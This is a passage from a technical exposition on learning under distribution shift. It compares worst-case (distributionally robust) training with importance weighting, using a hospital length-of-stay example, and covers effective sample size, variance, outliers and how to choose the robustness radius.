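$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,S)\le\rho}R_Q(h)=\min_{\lambda> 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_S\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]\Big\}$$

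$\lambda$ sets how strongly divergence is penalised, and it gets smaller as the radius grows. The second term is a kind of average of the losses that gives more weight to the high ones. It is close to the ordinary average when $\lambda$ is large and approaches the highest loss in the source as $\lambda$ shrinks. The adversary weights each example in proportion to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$.

For the hospital, a radius of 0.105 allows the share of older patients to range from about 4% to 40%. At a prediction of 3.6, the optimal Lagrange multiplier is about 3.26. An older patient's loss is 3.2 higher than a younger one's, so the older patient gets $e^{3.2/3.26}\approx 2.67$ times the weight, which matches the earlier weights of 2 and 0.75. The worst-case loss is again 3.84 and the prediction is again 3.6.

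A chi-square ball of radius $\rho = 0.125$ does this too. As long as no weight falls below zero, its worst-case loss is the average loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the losses, which here is 3.2 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 3.84. The worst-case loss therefore increases with the spread of the losses as well as their average.

With only two kinds of patient, these sets differ mainly in where they end. With many kinds of example, the choice of $f$ matters more, because it determines how sharply the adversary can concentrate weight on the worst cases. Duchi and Namkoong note that the Kullback–Leibler worst case is infinite if the losses have such a heavy tail that $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ has no finite average for any $\lambda > 0$. They leave open how best to choose $f$.

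### Moving examples to new points

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary moves examples instead of reweighting them. Kuhn and colleagues compare two distributions to piles of sand. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other, where effort is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. The ball contains every distribution the adversary can make from the source with effort at most $r$, including distributions that put probability on points where the source has none.

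Suppose the ball contains every distribution that can be reached by changing patients' stays by a root-mean-square of at most 1 day. At a prediction of 2.8 days, the adversary raises the loss most by moving every stay away from 2.8 in proportion to its distance. Younger patients' stays go from 2 days to 1.5 and older patients' from 6 to 8, which raises the loss from 2.56 to 6.76. The ball therefore covers older patients who stay 8 days, a case that reweighting could not handle.

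On the other hand, it does not cover a hospital with 40% older patients whose stays are still 2 and 6 days. That shift turns 20% of all patients from 2-day into 6-day cases, a root-mean-square change of about 1.8 days. The budget of 1 day allows at most about 26% older patients. The two kinds of set protect against different changes, so comparing their sizes is not useful.

The Wasserstein ball also leaves the hospital's prediction unchanged, though it gives the developer a more pessimistic estimate of the loss. Moves of at most $r$ can raise the root-mean-square error by at most $r$, and the proportional push raises it by exactly $r$, so the worst-case loss is $(\sqrt{R_S(a)}+r)^2$. This is lowest where $R_S(a)$ is lowest, at $a=2.8$.

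If effort is distance rather than squared distance, a simple bound applies:

$$\max_{W_1(Q,S)\le r}R_Q(h)\ \le\ R_S(h)+r\cdot\mathrm{Lip}(h)$$

The Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$, is the steepest rate at which the model's loss can change as an example moves. Moving a share of the examples some distance raises the average loss by at most the share times the distance times $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. The budget caps share times distance at $r$, so the average loss rises by at most $r\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. Absolute error has a rate of 1, but squared error gets steeper without limit, so the bound is useless for squared error unless the stays have an upper limit.

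Kuhn and colleagues prove that the bound is exact if the loss is convex and examples may move anywhere in space. In their proof, the adversary moves a smaller and smaller share of the data further and further. For example, with absolute error and a budget of 0.1, it might make one patient in 10,000 stay 1,000 days longer. The bound has to cover such a hospital, even though one is unlikely to exist.

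The bound matters most for models whose steepness depends on their parameters. A linear classifier's loss, for example, changes faster with the input when its coefficients are larger. If the adversary can move inputs but not outputs, worst-case training for many such models amounts to minimising the average loss plus $r$ times the size of the coefficients. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) shows that familiar regularisation penalties, used to prevent overfitting, are special cases of this. Such a penalty can therefore be interpreted as protection against shifts within the ball, with the radius setting its strength. For neural networks, the paper obtains only an approximation.

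A stricter version caps how far each example may move, rather than the total movement. The worst-case loss is then the average, over the source, of the highest loss within distance $r$ of each example. Adversarial training minimises this loss to defend a model against inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it.

### Sets that shift only the inputs

The divergence sets described so far let the adversary choose examples by their outputs as well as their inputs. This can cover some conditional shift, but it also lets the adversary favour examples whose loss is high only because of random noise in their outputs.

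In a noisier version of the hospital example, half the younger patients stay 1 day and half stay 3, so their mean is still 2, and the older ones still stay 6. A subpopulation must still be at least half the source. The worst-case hospital now has 40% older patients and 60% one-day cases, so worst-case training predicts 3.0, with a worst-case loss of 6.0. But if length of stay among younger patients is a matter of chance, no hospital will admit only the one-day cases, and only the age mix can shift. The worst loss for a prediction of 3.0 is then 4.8, while a prediction of 3.6 would have kept it to 4.44.

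*Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong) removes this problem by letting the adversary reweight only the inputs. The set contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a minimum share of the distribution of $x$, and the distribution of $y$ given $x$ stays fixed. The dual is the CVaR formula with the loss $\ell$ replaced by its expected value given the input, $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]$, so noise averages out before the adversary reweights. In the noisy hospital, this gives 3.6 and 4.44.

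Their demonstration fits a line through the origin to data with 85% of the points on the right and 15% on the left. The points on the right are noisy, while those on the left have no noise and follow the opposite slope. Ordinary training fits the right side and neglects the left. An adversary that sees outputs mostly picks noisy points on the right, so training against it also gives the left side little protection. Only the version whose adversary sees inputs alone finds a line that serves both sides.

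However, the developer has to know the expected loss at each input. With two age groups, the developer can average the loss within each group, and if several annotators label the same image, the developer can average over their labels. But when every input is unique, as most patients' full records are, there is only one output per input, so averaging isn't possible. For this case, Duchi and colleagues restrict the adversary to weights that vary smoothly with the input, so it can't raise one patient's weight without also raising the weights of similar patients. This requires a sensible measure of similarity, and their guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input variables grows, although they report low worst-case losses in practice even with many variables.

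Holding the distribution of $y$ given $x$ fixed brings back the covariate-shift assumption, which may be too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues give the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime. If income and location also matter but were not recorded, the relation between crime type and reoffending probably differs between groups. Duchi and colleagues offer an extension that allows a limited amount of variation of this kind.

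### Known groups

Sometimes a developer knows in advance which distinctions are likely to matter. Group DRO, the form that Sagawa and colleagues study, divides the source into groups $g=1,\dots,m$, each with a distribution $P_g$, and lets the target be any mixture of them. Since an average of group losses can't exceed the largest one, the worst mixture always consists of a single group, and the objective becomes

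$$\min_h\ \max_{g}\ R_{P_g}(h)$$

With two age groups, the worst-case loss of a single prediction $a$ in the hospital is the larger of $(a-2)^2$ and $(a-6)^2$. Predicting 4 minimises it, giving a loss of 4 whatever the age mix. Reweighting the data so that half the patients are older leads to the same prediction, and this is the mix for which the best single prediction has the highest loss.

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test the method. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. Most backgrounds matched the bird, so a classifier could do well in training by looking at the background. The combinations of bird and background form four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, about 1.2%.

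In the example, a CVaR set with a minimum share of one half would let the group grow to at most 2.3%. Letting it grow to 100% would require a minimum share of 1.2%, and the adversary could then pick any 56 images, including blurred or mislabelled ones. Group DRO lets the group grow to 100% while keeping the mix inside each group fixed. The developer has to label the groups in the training data, but not when the model is in use. Group DRO does not cover shifts within a group, such as older patients who now stay 8 days.

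In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) penalise the adversary for moving the group weights away from equal weights. With no penalty this is group DRO, with a very heavy penalty it becomes training on all groups equally, and penalties in between give intermediate versions. Cao and Li prove that their algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case loss for a single neuron, where the loss is not convex.

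### Training on mini-batches

Large models learn from small random batches of data, with one small parameter update per batch. Worst-case objectives are harder to train this way than ordinary ones, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with the losses of all the other examples.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse the obvious approach, which is to let the adversary work within each batch:

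1. Draw a batch at random and compute the loss of each example.
2. Find the worst-case weights for that batch. For CVaR with a minimum share of one half and ten examples, the five with the highest losses get a weight of 1/5 each and the others get zero.
3. Move the parameters in the direction that reduces the weighted loss, and draw a new batch.

The worst-case loss within a batch is, on average, slightly lower than the worst-case loss over the whole source. In the hospital, at a prediction of 3.6, the true worst-case loss is 3.84. Batches of two patients give 3.71 on average, because a batch with two older patients counts as 100% older, the same as a batch with one. Batches of ten give 3.835. Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$, where $n$ is the batch size, and in their experiments on images it was negligible with batches as small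 as 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than using the full dataset at every step.

The developer can also minimise CVaR through its dual, training the threshold $\eta$ together with the model so that each example contributes only if its loss is above the current threshold. This removes the bias, but Levy and colleagues' bounds for the dual method grow with $1/\alpha^2$, compared with $1/\alpha$ for their best method, so the dual method is less attractive for protecting small subpopulations.

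Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm for group DRO keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws examples from a group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and then takes a training step scaled by the group's weight. If the hospital's prediction starts at 2.8 with equal weights, older patients have a loss of 10.24 and younger patients 0.64, so the older patients' weight grows and pulls the prediction up. Once the prediction passes 4, younger patients have the higher loss and their weight starts to recover. The prediction can oscillate around 4, but its average over the steps converges to 4.

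An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Its convergence proof covers only convex losses, so the evidence for using it on neural networks comes from experiments.

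## How each method raises variance

Importance weighting and worst-case training both give some source examples more weight than others. An average dominated by a few heavily weighted examples is less precise than an unweighted average of the same number of examples, so the trained model depends more on which examples happened to be in the sample. Importance weighting loses more precision when the target is further from the source, and worst-case training loses more when the developer asks for more protection against shift.

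### Effective sample size

Suppose a developer wants the target average $\mu$ of some quantity $g$, such as a loss or a length of stay. They have $n$ source examples with known weights, and they divide the weighted sum of $g$ by the total weight. For large $n$, the error of this estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,(g_i-\mu)$$

Each term has mean zero over the source, because the reweighting identity turns its expectation into the target average of $g-\mu$. The terms are also independent, so the variance of the estimate is

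$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2(g-\mu)^2]=\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_T[w\,(g-\mu)^2]\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_T[w]\,\mathrm{Var}_T(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}_T(g)$$

Both equalities use the identity to trade one factor of $w$ for a change from source to target. The approximation in the middle treats the squared deviations as unrelated to the weights, a step that the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) spells out in its derivation. An ordinary average of $m$ examples from the target would have variance $\mathrm{Var}_T(g)/m$. The two are equal when

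$$m=\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]}$$

This $m$ is the effective sample size. The weights average 1, so their mean square is 1 plus their variance, and any shift makes $m$ smaller than $n$.

For the toy hospital whose target has 40% older patients, the weights are 0.75 and 2, and the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5625 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.25. Removing the bias therefore reduces the effective sample size only slightly, to $n/1.25 = 0.8n$.

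The variance increases much more if only 1% of source patients are older and the target has 50%. An older patient then gets a weight of 50 and a younger one about 0.505, so the mean squared weight is 25.25 and the effective sample size is about 4% of $n$. Of 1,000 source patients, roughly ten are older, and those ten carry about half the total weight. The weighted average is about as precise as an average over 40 patients from the target.

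Small shifts in many features can together make the variance large. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both distributions, and its mean is 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target. The weight is $e^{x/2-1/8}$ and its mean square is $e^{1/4}\approx1.28$, which reduces the effective sample size by about a fifth. With 20 such independent features, the mean squares multiply to $e^{5}\approx148$, so 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 67. If only one of the 20 features affects the output, weights based on that feature alone bring the mean square back to 1.28. Weighting in a learned representation is attractive because it can allow this kind of reduction.

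Developers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights in their own sample, as $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. This estimate can be far too high. In the 20-feature example, half of the 148 comes from inputs more than about 4.5 standard deviations out in the direction of the shift, where only about four source examples in a million lie. A sample of 10,000 will usually contain none of them, so its weights will vary less than weights across the whole source distribution. Similarly, a sample of 100 patients from the source with 1% older patients has a 37% chance of containing no older patients. All the weights are then equal, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 100 for a prediction of 2 days, when the best prediction is 4.

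Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, list further flaws in the formula. The exact definition, which *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) also uses, is a ratio of the variances of two estimators. It depends on the quantity being estimated, which the formula ignores. For the average stay in the hospital with 40% older patients, the exact figure is $0.67n$, but the formula gives $0.8n$, because the older patients have both the larger weights and the larger deviations from the mean. The formula can also be too low. If the source has 50% older patients and the target 20%, it gives $0.74n$, but the exact figure is $1.56n$. Source data are better than target data here because they contain more of the patients who make the average uncertain. The formula misses such gains because it can never exceed $n$, and it can't reveal that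 an estimator's variance is infinite because it can never fall below 1. A low value is therefore a sign of trouble, but a high value is little evidence that the estimator is reliable.

### When correct weights still fail

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, started from the observation that importance weighting sometimes fails in practice even though its estimate is unbiased. They assume that the developer knows the weights exactly, which isolates the variance. For a fixed model $h$, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than $M$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

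$$R_T(h)\le\hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\log(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted average loss on the sample. The square root contains $n/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, the effective sample size. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the two extra terms add up to 0.08 if there is no shift. With weights of 50 and 0.505 they add up to 0.49, so the guarantee is nearly worthless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the order of $\sqrt{(\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]-1)/n}$, under mild conditions, so a cleverer proof would not remove the dependence on the mean squared weight.

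The weights are often unbounded, even for two normal distributions with the same variance but different means. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible if the mean squared weight is finite, although their simplest bound then shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$.

For bell curves, whether it is finite depends on the widths. The mean squared weight is the integral of the squared target density divided by the source density. Far from the centre, the squared target density falls like $e^{-x^2/\sigma_T^2}$, and dividing by the source density multiplies it by $e^{x^2/(2\sigma_S^2)}$. The integral is finite only if the first effect wins, which requires

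$$\sigma_S>\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71\,\sigma_T$$

The source can be somewhat narrower than the target, but not much narrower. Where the two distributions are centred doesn't affect this condition.

The simulation in the paper has one case on each side of this line. Source and target are each an even mixture of two bell curves in the plane, and they share one centre and differ in the other. The correct label is positive inside a circle around the shared centre, and the models are straight lines touching that circle. With a ratio of standard deviations of 0.75, the test error falls quickly as the sample grows. With a ratio of 0.3, it stays close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples and varies a great deal between runs. (The paper's text and its figure caption state the ratio in opposite directions. Its derivation supports source over target, since 0.3 then falls below the 0.71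 threshold.)

More data helps little in the bad case, as another example from the paper shows. Suppose both curves have the same centre, but the source has standard deviation 1 and the target 10. The most extreme point in a source sample of size $n$ lies at about $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and its weight grows almost in proportion to $n$. A larger sample therefore tends to include a more extreme point with a larger weight, so a handful of points still determines which model is chosen.

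### Accepting some bias to reduce variance

The obvious remedy is to make the large weights smaller. If $u(x)$ replaces $w(x)$, the weighted loss is off by $\mathbb{E}_S[(w-u)\,\ell]$ on average, and that is the bias. Truncation, also called capping or clipping, sets $u=\min(w,\theta)$ for some limit $\theta$. Flattening sets $u=w^\lambda$ with an exponent $\lambda$ between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting). Here is what they do to the hospital with 1% older patients in the source and 50% in the target:

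| Weights | Older / younger | Prediction with unlimited data | Excess loss | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 50 / 0.505 | 4.00 | 0 | 4% of $n$ |
| Capped at 10 | 10 / 0.505 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 29% of $n$ |
| Exponent 1/2 | 7.07 / 0.71 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 60% of $n$ |
| None | 1 / 1 | 2.04 | 3.84 | 100% of $n$ |

With 1,000 source patients, the random error of the fully weighted prediction adds only about 0.1 to the excess loss. Both remedies do more harm than good here, because the large weights are correct and essential to the model. In the 0.75 case, Cortes and colleagues similarly found that capping weights had no effect until the cap reached the largest 1%, and then the error rose. They expect capping to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error.

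Their alternative sorts the examples by weight, divides them into equal-sized groups, and gives every example the average weight of its group. One group means equal weights, and one example per group means full weighting. They use cross-validation to choose a number of groups in between. On the same task, this method learned faster than full weighting.

Smaller weights pay off when the outputs are noisy or the model is close to well-specified, since full weighting then has little bias to remove. The trouble is that a developer rarely knows in advance how close to well-specified the model is. Zhang, Xie and Zhang, in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, avoid committing to one exponent. Their method for linear models works as follows:

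1. Estimate the weights from source inputs and unlabelled target inputs.
2. Fit one model for each exponent on a grid such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1.
3. Choose a weighted average of these models that stays close, on the target inputs, to the fully weighted one, while paying a penalty for variance.

Without the penalty, the third step would always return the fully weighted model, because that model is at distance zero from itself. Unless the model class is well-specified, each model with an exponent below 1 adds bias to the average. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the weights are bounded and estimated accurately enough, the average's excess loss under misspecification approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates. When the model is well-specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size correctly pushes the average towards ordinary training.

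One test of the method used US birth records, predicting birth weight in 2024 from a linear model fitted to between 50 and 200 records from 2016. Averaging with the growing penalty had the smallest average error at every sample size. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every size, and clipping the top tenth of the weights barely improved it. The differences were small. With 50 records, the average gap to the best method in each repetition was 0.0103 squared kilograms for averaging, 0.0112 for no weighting and 0.0142 for full weighting. Still, this ranking is what one would expect from few records and a modest shift.

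Doubly robust estimation, which Kato and colleagues introduced for covariate shift in 2023, reduces what the weights have to do. The developer first trains a pilot model $\hat f_0$ on source data, uses its predictions as stand-ins for the missing target outputs, and then corrects them with the weighted errors that the pilot makes on the source. For squared error, the final model $f$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_S}\sum_{i=1}^{n_S}\hat w(x_i)\Big[(y_i-f(x_i))^2-(\hat f_0(x_i)-f(x_i))^2\Big]+\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j=1}^{n_T}\big(\hat f_0(x_j^T)-f(x_j^T)\big)^2$$

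where $\hat w$ is the estimated weight. For the one-number hospital model, the minimum is the pilot's average prediction over the target plus the weighted average of its source errors. Go back to 20% older patients in the source and 40% in the target, and suppose that the pilot wrongly predicts 5 days for older patients, and that the estimated weights are 1.5 and 0.875 when they should be 2 and 0.75. The pilot alone gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, and the weights alone also give 3.2. The doubly robust estimate is 3.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 × (6 − 5) = 3.5, close to the correct 3.6. The remaining error of 0.1 is the product of the weight error (0.5), the pilot error (1 day) and the share of older patients in the source.

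*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) turns this into a finite-sample guarantee. Its bound on the excess loss contains the error of the weights multiplied by the error of the pilot, plus terms that shrink as the two samples grow. One accurate estimate is therefore enough, and two moderately accurate ones may be enough too. The guarantee assumes a well-specified model and a fixed limit on the estimated weights, and that limit multiplies the sampling terms. Large weights still amplify the noise in the outputs, which no pilot can predict. If both estimates are poor in the same region, typically one with few source examples, the product of their errors is also large there.

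Estimating weights that have no upper limit is difficult in itself. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues first estimate the ratio of the target density to a mixture of the source and target densities, which can't exceed 2 when the mixture is even. They truncate the estimate just below that limit and convert it back to an ordinary weight. A true weight of 50 corresponds to a mixture ratio of about 1.96. An estimate 1% too low converts to a weight of 33, and one 1% too high converts to 101, so the truncation is essential and the mixture ratio has to be very accurate.

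Their theory puts a price on that accuracy. For kernel regression, a flexible method whose predictions depend on similarity to the training inputs, they get close to the best possible convergence rate if the number of unlabelled examples grows faster than the number of labelled ones. In the least smooth case they cover, it has to grow like the square, so a thousandfold increase in labelled data calls for a millionfold increase in unlabelled data. They also acknowledge that smoothing, truncation and conversion all leave some bias, and they have no correction for it yet. (If the weights are bounded, kernel regression can do without them altogether.)

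### Why worst-case objectives are noisy

Worst-case training does not require estimating weights, but the adversary's weights still raise variance by reducing the effective sample size. With a minimum share of 5%, the adversary gives a weight of 20 to the 5% of examples with the highest loss and zero to the rest. The mean squared weight is 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the effective sample size is $n/20$, or 5% of $n$. For a minimum share $\alpha$, the effective sample size is $\alpha n$.

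The connection is even closer for a chi-square ball. Its constraint, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_S[(w-1)^2]\le\rho$, is the same as $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\le1+2\rho$. The radius $\rho$ therefore sets the lowest effective sample size that the adversary can cause, $n/(1+2\rho)$. The radius of 0.125 that covered the hospital with 40% older patients limits the second moment to 1.25 and keeps the effective sample size at or above $0.8n$, the same values as with importance weighting.

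High-loss examples are also rare in training batches. A batch of 64 contains about three examples from the worst 5%, and those three determine the update. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) gives the resulting noise as a likely reason why training on the dual formula fails for deep networks. It proposes starting with the ordinary average loss and gradually sampling difficult examples more often. Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025), in *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, study engineering problems in which computing each loss requires a slow simulation. They use a faster approximation to guess which cases will have high losses, oversample those, and correct for the oversampling with importance weights, so here importance sampling reduces the variance of a worst-case objective. Such methods can reduce computation only so far, because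 Levy and colleagues prove that the number of gradient computations has to grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$ in the hardest cases. With a fixed dataset, better sampling also removes only the noise that comes from using batches. If the worst 5% of the dataset contains 50 examples, the objective is still estimated from those 50.

How much data is enough depends on the shape of the ambiguity set as well as its radius. Duchi and Namkoong study f-divergences whose function grows like $t^k$ for large weights $t$. A smaller $k$ makes extreme weights cheaper for the adversary, so the set is larger. For bounded losses, they prove that the gap between the learned model's worst-case loss and the best achievable one shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, like

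$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)},\qquad k_*=\frac{k}{k-1}$$

At $k=2$, the chi-square case, the convergence rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much at $k=1.5$ and 32 times as much at $k=1.25$. Matching lower bounds rule out faster convergence by any method on the hardest distributions.

In the hard distributions, a rare event has a large effect on the worst-case loss. Suppose a model's loss is 1 in one case out of 1,000 and 0 otherwise. A chi-square ball of radius 0.5 lets the adversary raise the frequency of the bad case from 0.1% to about 3.3%, so the worst-case loss is about 0.033. A sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad cases, and the estimated worst-case loss is then 0. If the sample contains two bad cases, the estimate is 0.047. The ordinary average loss would be off by only 0.001 in either sample. Duchi and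 Namkoong add that these rates need not describe typical behaviour, because the model's parameters eventually converge at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate when the problem is fixed and sufficiently smooth.

### Outliers

Worst-case training gives more weight to examples with high losses, including mislabeled ones. If 1% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, they make up 1% of the weight in ordinary training, 20% in a 5% subpopulation objective, and all of it when the minimum subpopulation share is 1%. Robust statistics has the opposite aim of limiting the influence of bad data, and *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) points out that the worst-case distribution tends to push outlying points further out.

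In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by training a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both worst-case objectives, the subpopulation one and a chi-square one, had lower accuracy than ordinary training, on average and for the worst demographic group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The training loss fell smoothly, so the optimiser was not the cause. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, worst-case training was stable and accurate. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did slightly worse and worst-case training did much worse.

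The label-flipping half of the experiment is more convincing because the mislabeled examples are known. In the other half, nobody checked the 1,000 removed examples, and some may have been unusual but correct cases that worst-case training is meant to protect. *Contextures* (2025), which retells the experiment, acknowledges this objection.

*DORO* discards a fixed fraction of each batch, the examples with the highest losses, and applies the worst-case objective to the rest. This improved accuracy and stability, but like truncation it ignores examples that may matter most, and a genuine subgroup smaller than the discarded fraction can disappear from the objective altogether. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) proposes, as sanity checks, that any method combining robustness to outliers and to distribution shift should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust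 learning when there is no shift, and to ordinary worst-case training when there are no outliers. According to the paper, many earlier combinations struggle to keep such properties or to guarantee efficient computation.

### The two costs side by side

Worst-case training needs no target data, but it can raise variance as much as importance weighting does. In the 20-feature example, a chi-square ball needs a radius of about 74 to include the target. The adversary can then choose weights with a mean square of 148, the same as the importance weights. If it uses the full radius, the effective sample size is the same as under importance weighting, and the weighted distribution usually doesn't match the target.

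In the hospital with 1% older patients in the source, the two methods distribute weight differently. Suppose the stays are noisy, so that no two patients have the same loss. To protect against a target with 50% older patients, the developer has to allow weights of up to 50, which means a minimum share of 2%. If the older patients all have high losses, they fill half of that 2%. Worst-case training gives the other half of the weight to the younger patients with the most extreme stays, who make up another 1% of the source, while importance weighting spreads it over all the younger patients. With 1,000 source patients, the effective sample size is about 20 for worst-case training and 40 for importance weighting.

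The developer can also detect the added variance earlier with importance weighting, because a rough effective sample size can be computed before training and without looking at any outputs. In worst-case training, an outlier becomes visible only after it has begun to affect the model.

Both methods have lower variance if the developer can collect more labelled examples of the rare kind. Adding 100 older patients to the 1,000 patients in the source raises the share of older patients from 1% to 10%. For a target with 50% older patients, this raises the effective sample size of importance weighting from about 40 to about 400. Worst-case training can then cover the same target with a minimum share of 20%, which raises its effective sample size from 20 to 220.

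## Conservatism and the choice of radius

Collecting more records of older patients lowers variance, but worst-case training also loses performance when the shift it guards against doesn't happen, and more source data doesn't fix this. If a developer asks for protection against any share of older patients up to 40%, the model predicts 3.6 days, whether the source sample holds a thousand patients or a million. If the next hospital has 20% older patients, like the old one, 2.8 days would have been a better prediction. This lost performance is called conservatism, and it is measured by excess loss.

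| Share of older patients in the target | Best single prediction | Excess loss of ordinary training (2.8) | Excess loss of worst-case training (3.6) | Total loss of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 2.88 |
| 20% (no shift) | 2.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 3.20 |
| 40% (edge of the set) | 3.6 | 0.64 | 0 | 3.84 |
| 70% (outside the set) | 4.8 | 4.00 | 1.44 | 4.80 |

Each excess loss is again the squared distance from the best single prediction. The last column adds the loss that no single prediction can avoid. Worst-case training's guarantee, a loss of at most 3.84, applies only to this column. It holds in the first three rows and fails at 70% because the target lies outside the set. Yet predicting 3.6 does much better than predicting 2.8 at 70%, and much worse at 10%, where the guarantee holds. So knowing whether the target is inside the set does little to show which model does better.

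The two models have equal loss when 30% of patients are older, because the best prediction there is 3.2, halfway between their predictions. Averaged over several possible targets, the excess squared-error loss of a prediction is its squared distance from the average of the best predictions, plus a term that is the same for every prediction. Worst-case training therefore has lower average loss only if the average share of older patients across those targets is above 30%. If the share is as likely to fall as to rise by the same amount, the average loss of ordinary training is lower by 0.64, however large the shifts are.

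### Why source data cannot fix the radius

The source sample depends only on the source distribution and chance, so the same sample is compatible with every later target. Suppose two developers have the same 1,000 records, but one model goes to a hospital with 10% older patients and the other to a hospital with 70%. Any rule that computes a radius from the records gives both developers the same radius. If that radius leads to 3.6, the first developer loses 1.28 compared with ordinary training, and the second gains 2.56. More source records would not help, because both developers would still have the same ones.

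Cross-validation on source data does not give a suitable radius either. As with importance weighting, 2.8 scores better than 3.6 on held-out source patients, so cross-validation will select a radius of zero, or one just large enough to reduce overfitting. Weighted cross-validation would need a target sample.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, likewise find that training data alone provide no principled criterion for choosing the radius. They cite Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, for the broader point that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Sutter and colleagues assume some structural knowledge of the target and use worst-case training to handle the uncertainty from a limited sample.

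The developer can at least use source data to estimate how much protection raises the loss if nothing shifts. In the hospital example, covering shares up to 25% raises it by 0.04, up to 30% by 0.16, up to 40% by 0.64 and up to 50% by 1.44. Moving the prediction from 2.8 to 3.0 raises the loss by 0.04 without a shift and lowers it by 0.28 if the share rises to 40%. But it raises the loss by 0.36 if the share falls to zero, and the source data do not show which way the share will go.

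### Sampling error and shift

Much of the theory of worst-case training derives a radius from the sample to cover sampling error rather than a shift between populations. If 20% of a hospital's patients are older, the share in a sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of that, and a chi-square ball with a radius of about 0.002 covers this range. With 100,000 patients, the radius falls to about 0.00002. Covering a hospital with 40% older patients takes a radius of 0.125, which would match the sampling error only for a sample of about 15 patients.

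Kuhn and colleagues describe three cases, depending on how fast the radius shrinks as the sample size $N$ grows. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, its effect disappears in the sampling noise and the method behaves like ordinary training. At exactly that rate it acts as a regulariser whose effect is comparable to the noise. If it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the ambiguity set dominates the result. (A divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, so the matching rate for a divergence ball is $1/N$.)

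A Wasserstein ball needs a larger radius to contain the true source distribution with a given confidence. In $d > 2$ dimensions, the required radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ with sample size $N$, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as much data. For linear prediction models, a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough.

A radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows does not protect against a target that differs from the source. Li and colleagues describe such a radius as a tool against overfitting, and Kuhn and colleagues leave distribution shift out of their review of guarantees. Protection against shift needs a radius that stays fixed as the sample grows, so the predictions remain conservative. With unlimited data, the hospital's prediction returns to 2.8 if the radius vanishes but remains at 3.6 if the radius is fixed at 0.125.

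### Two terms that move in opposite directions

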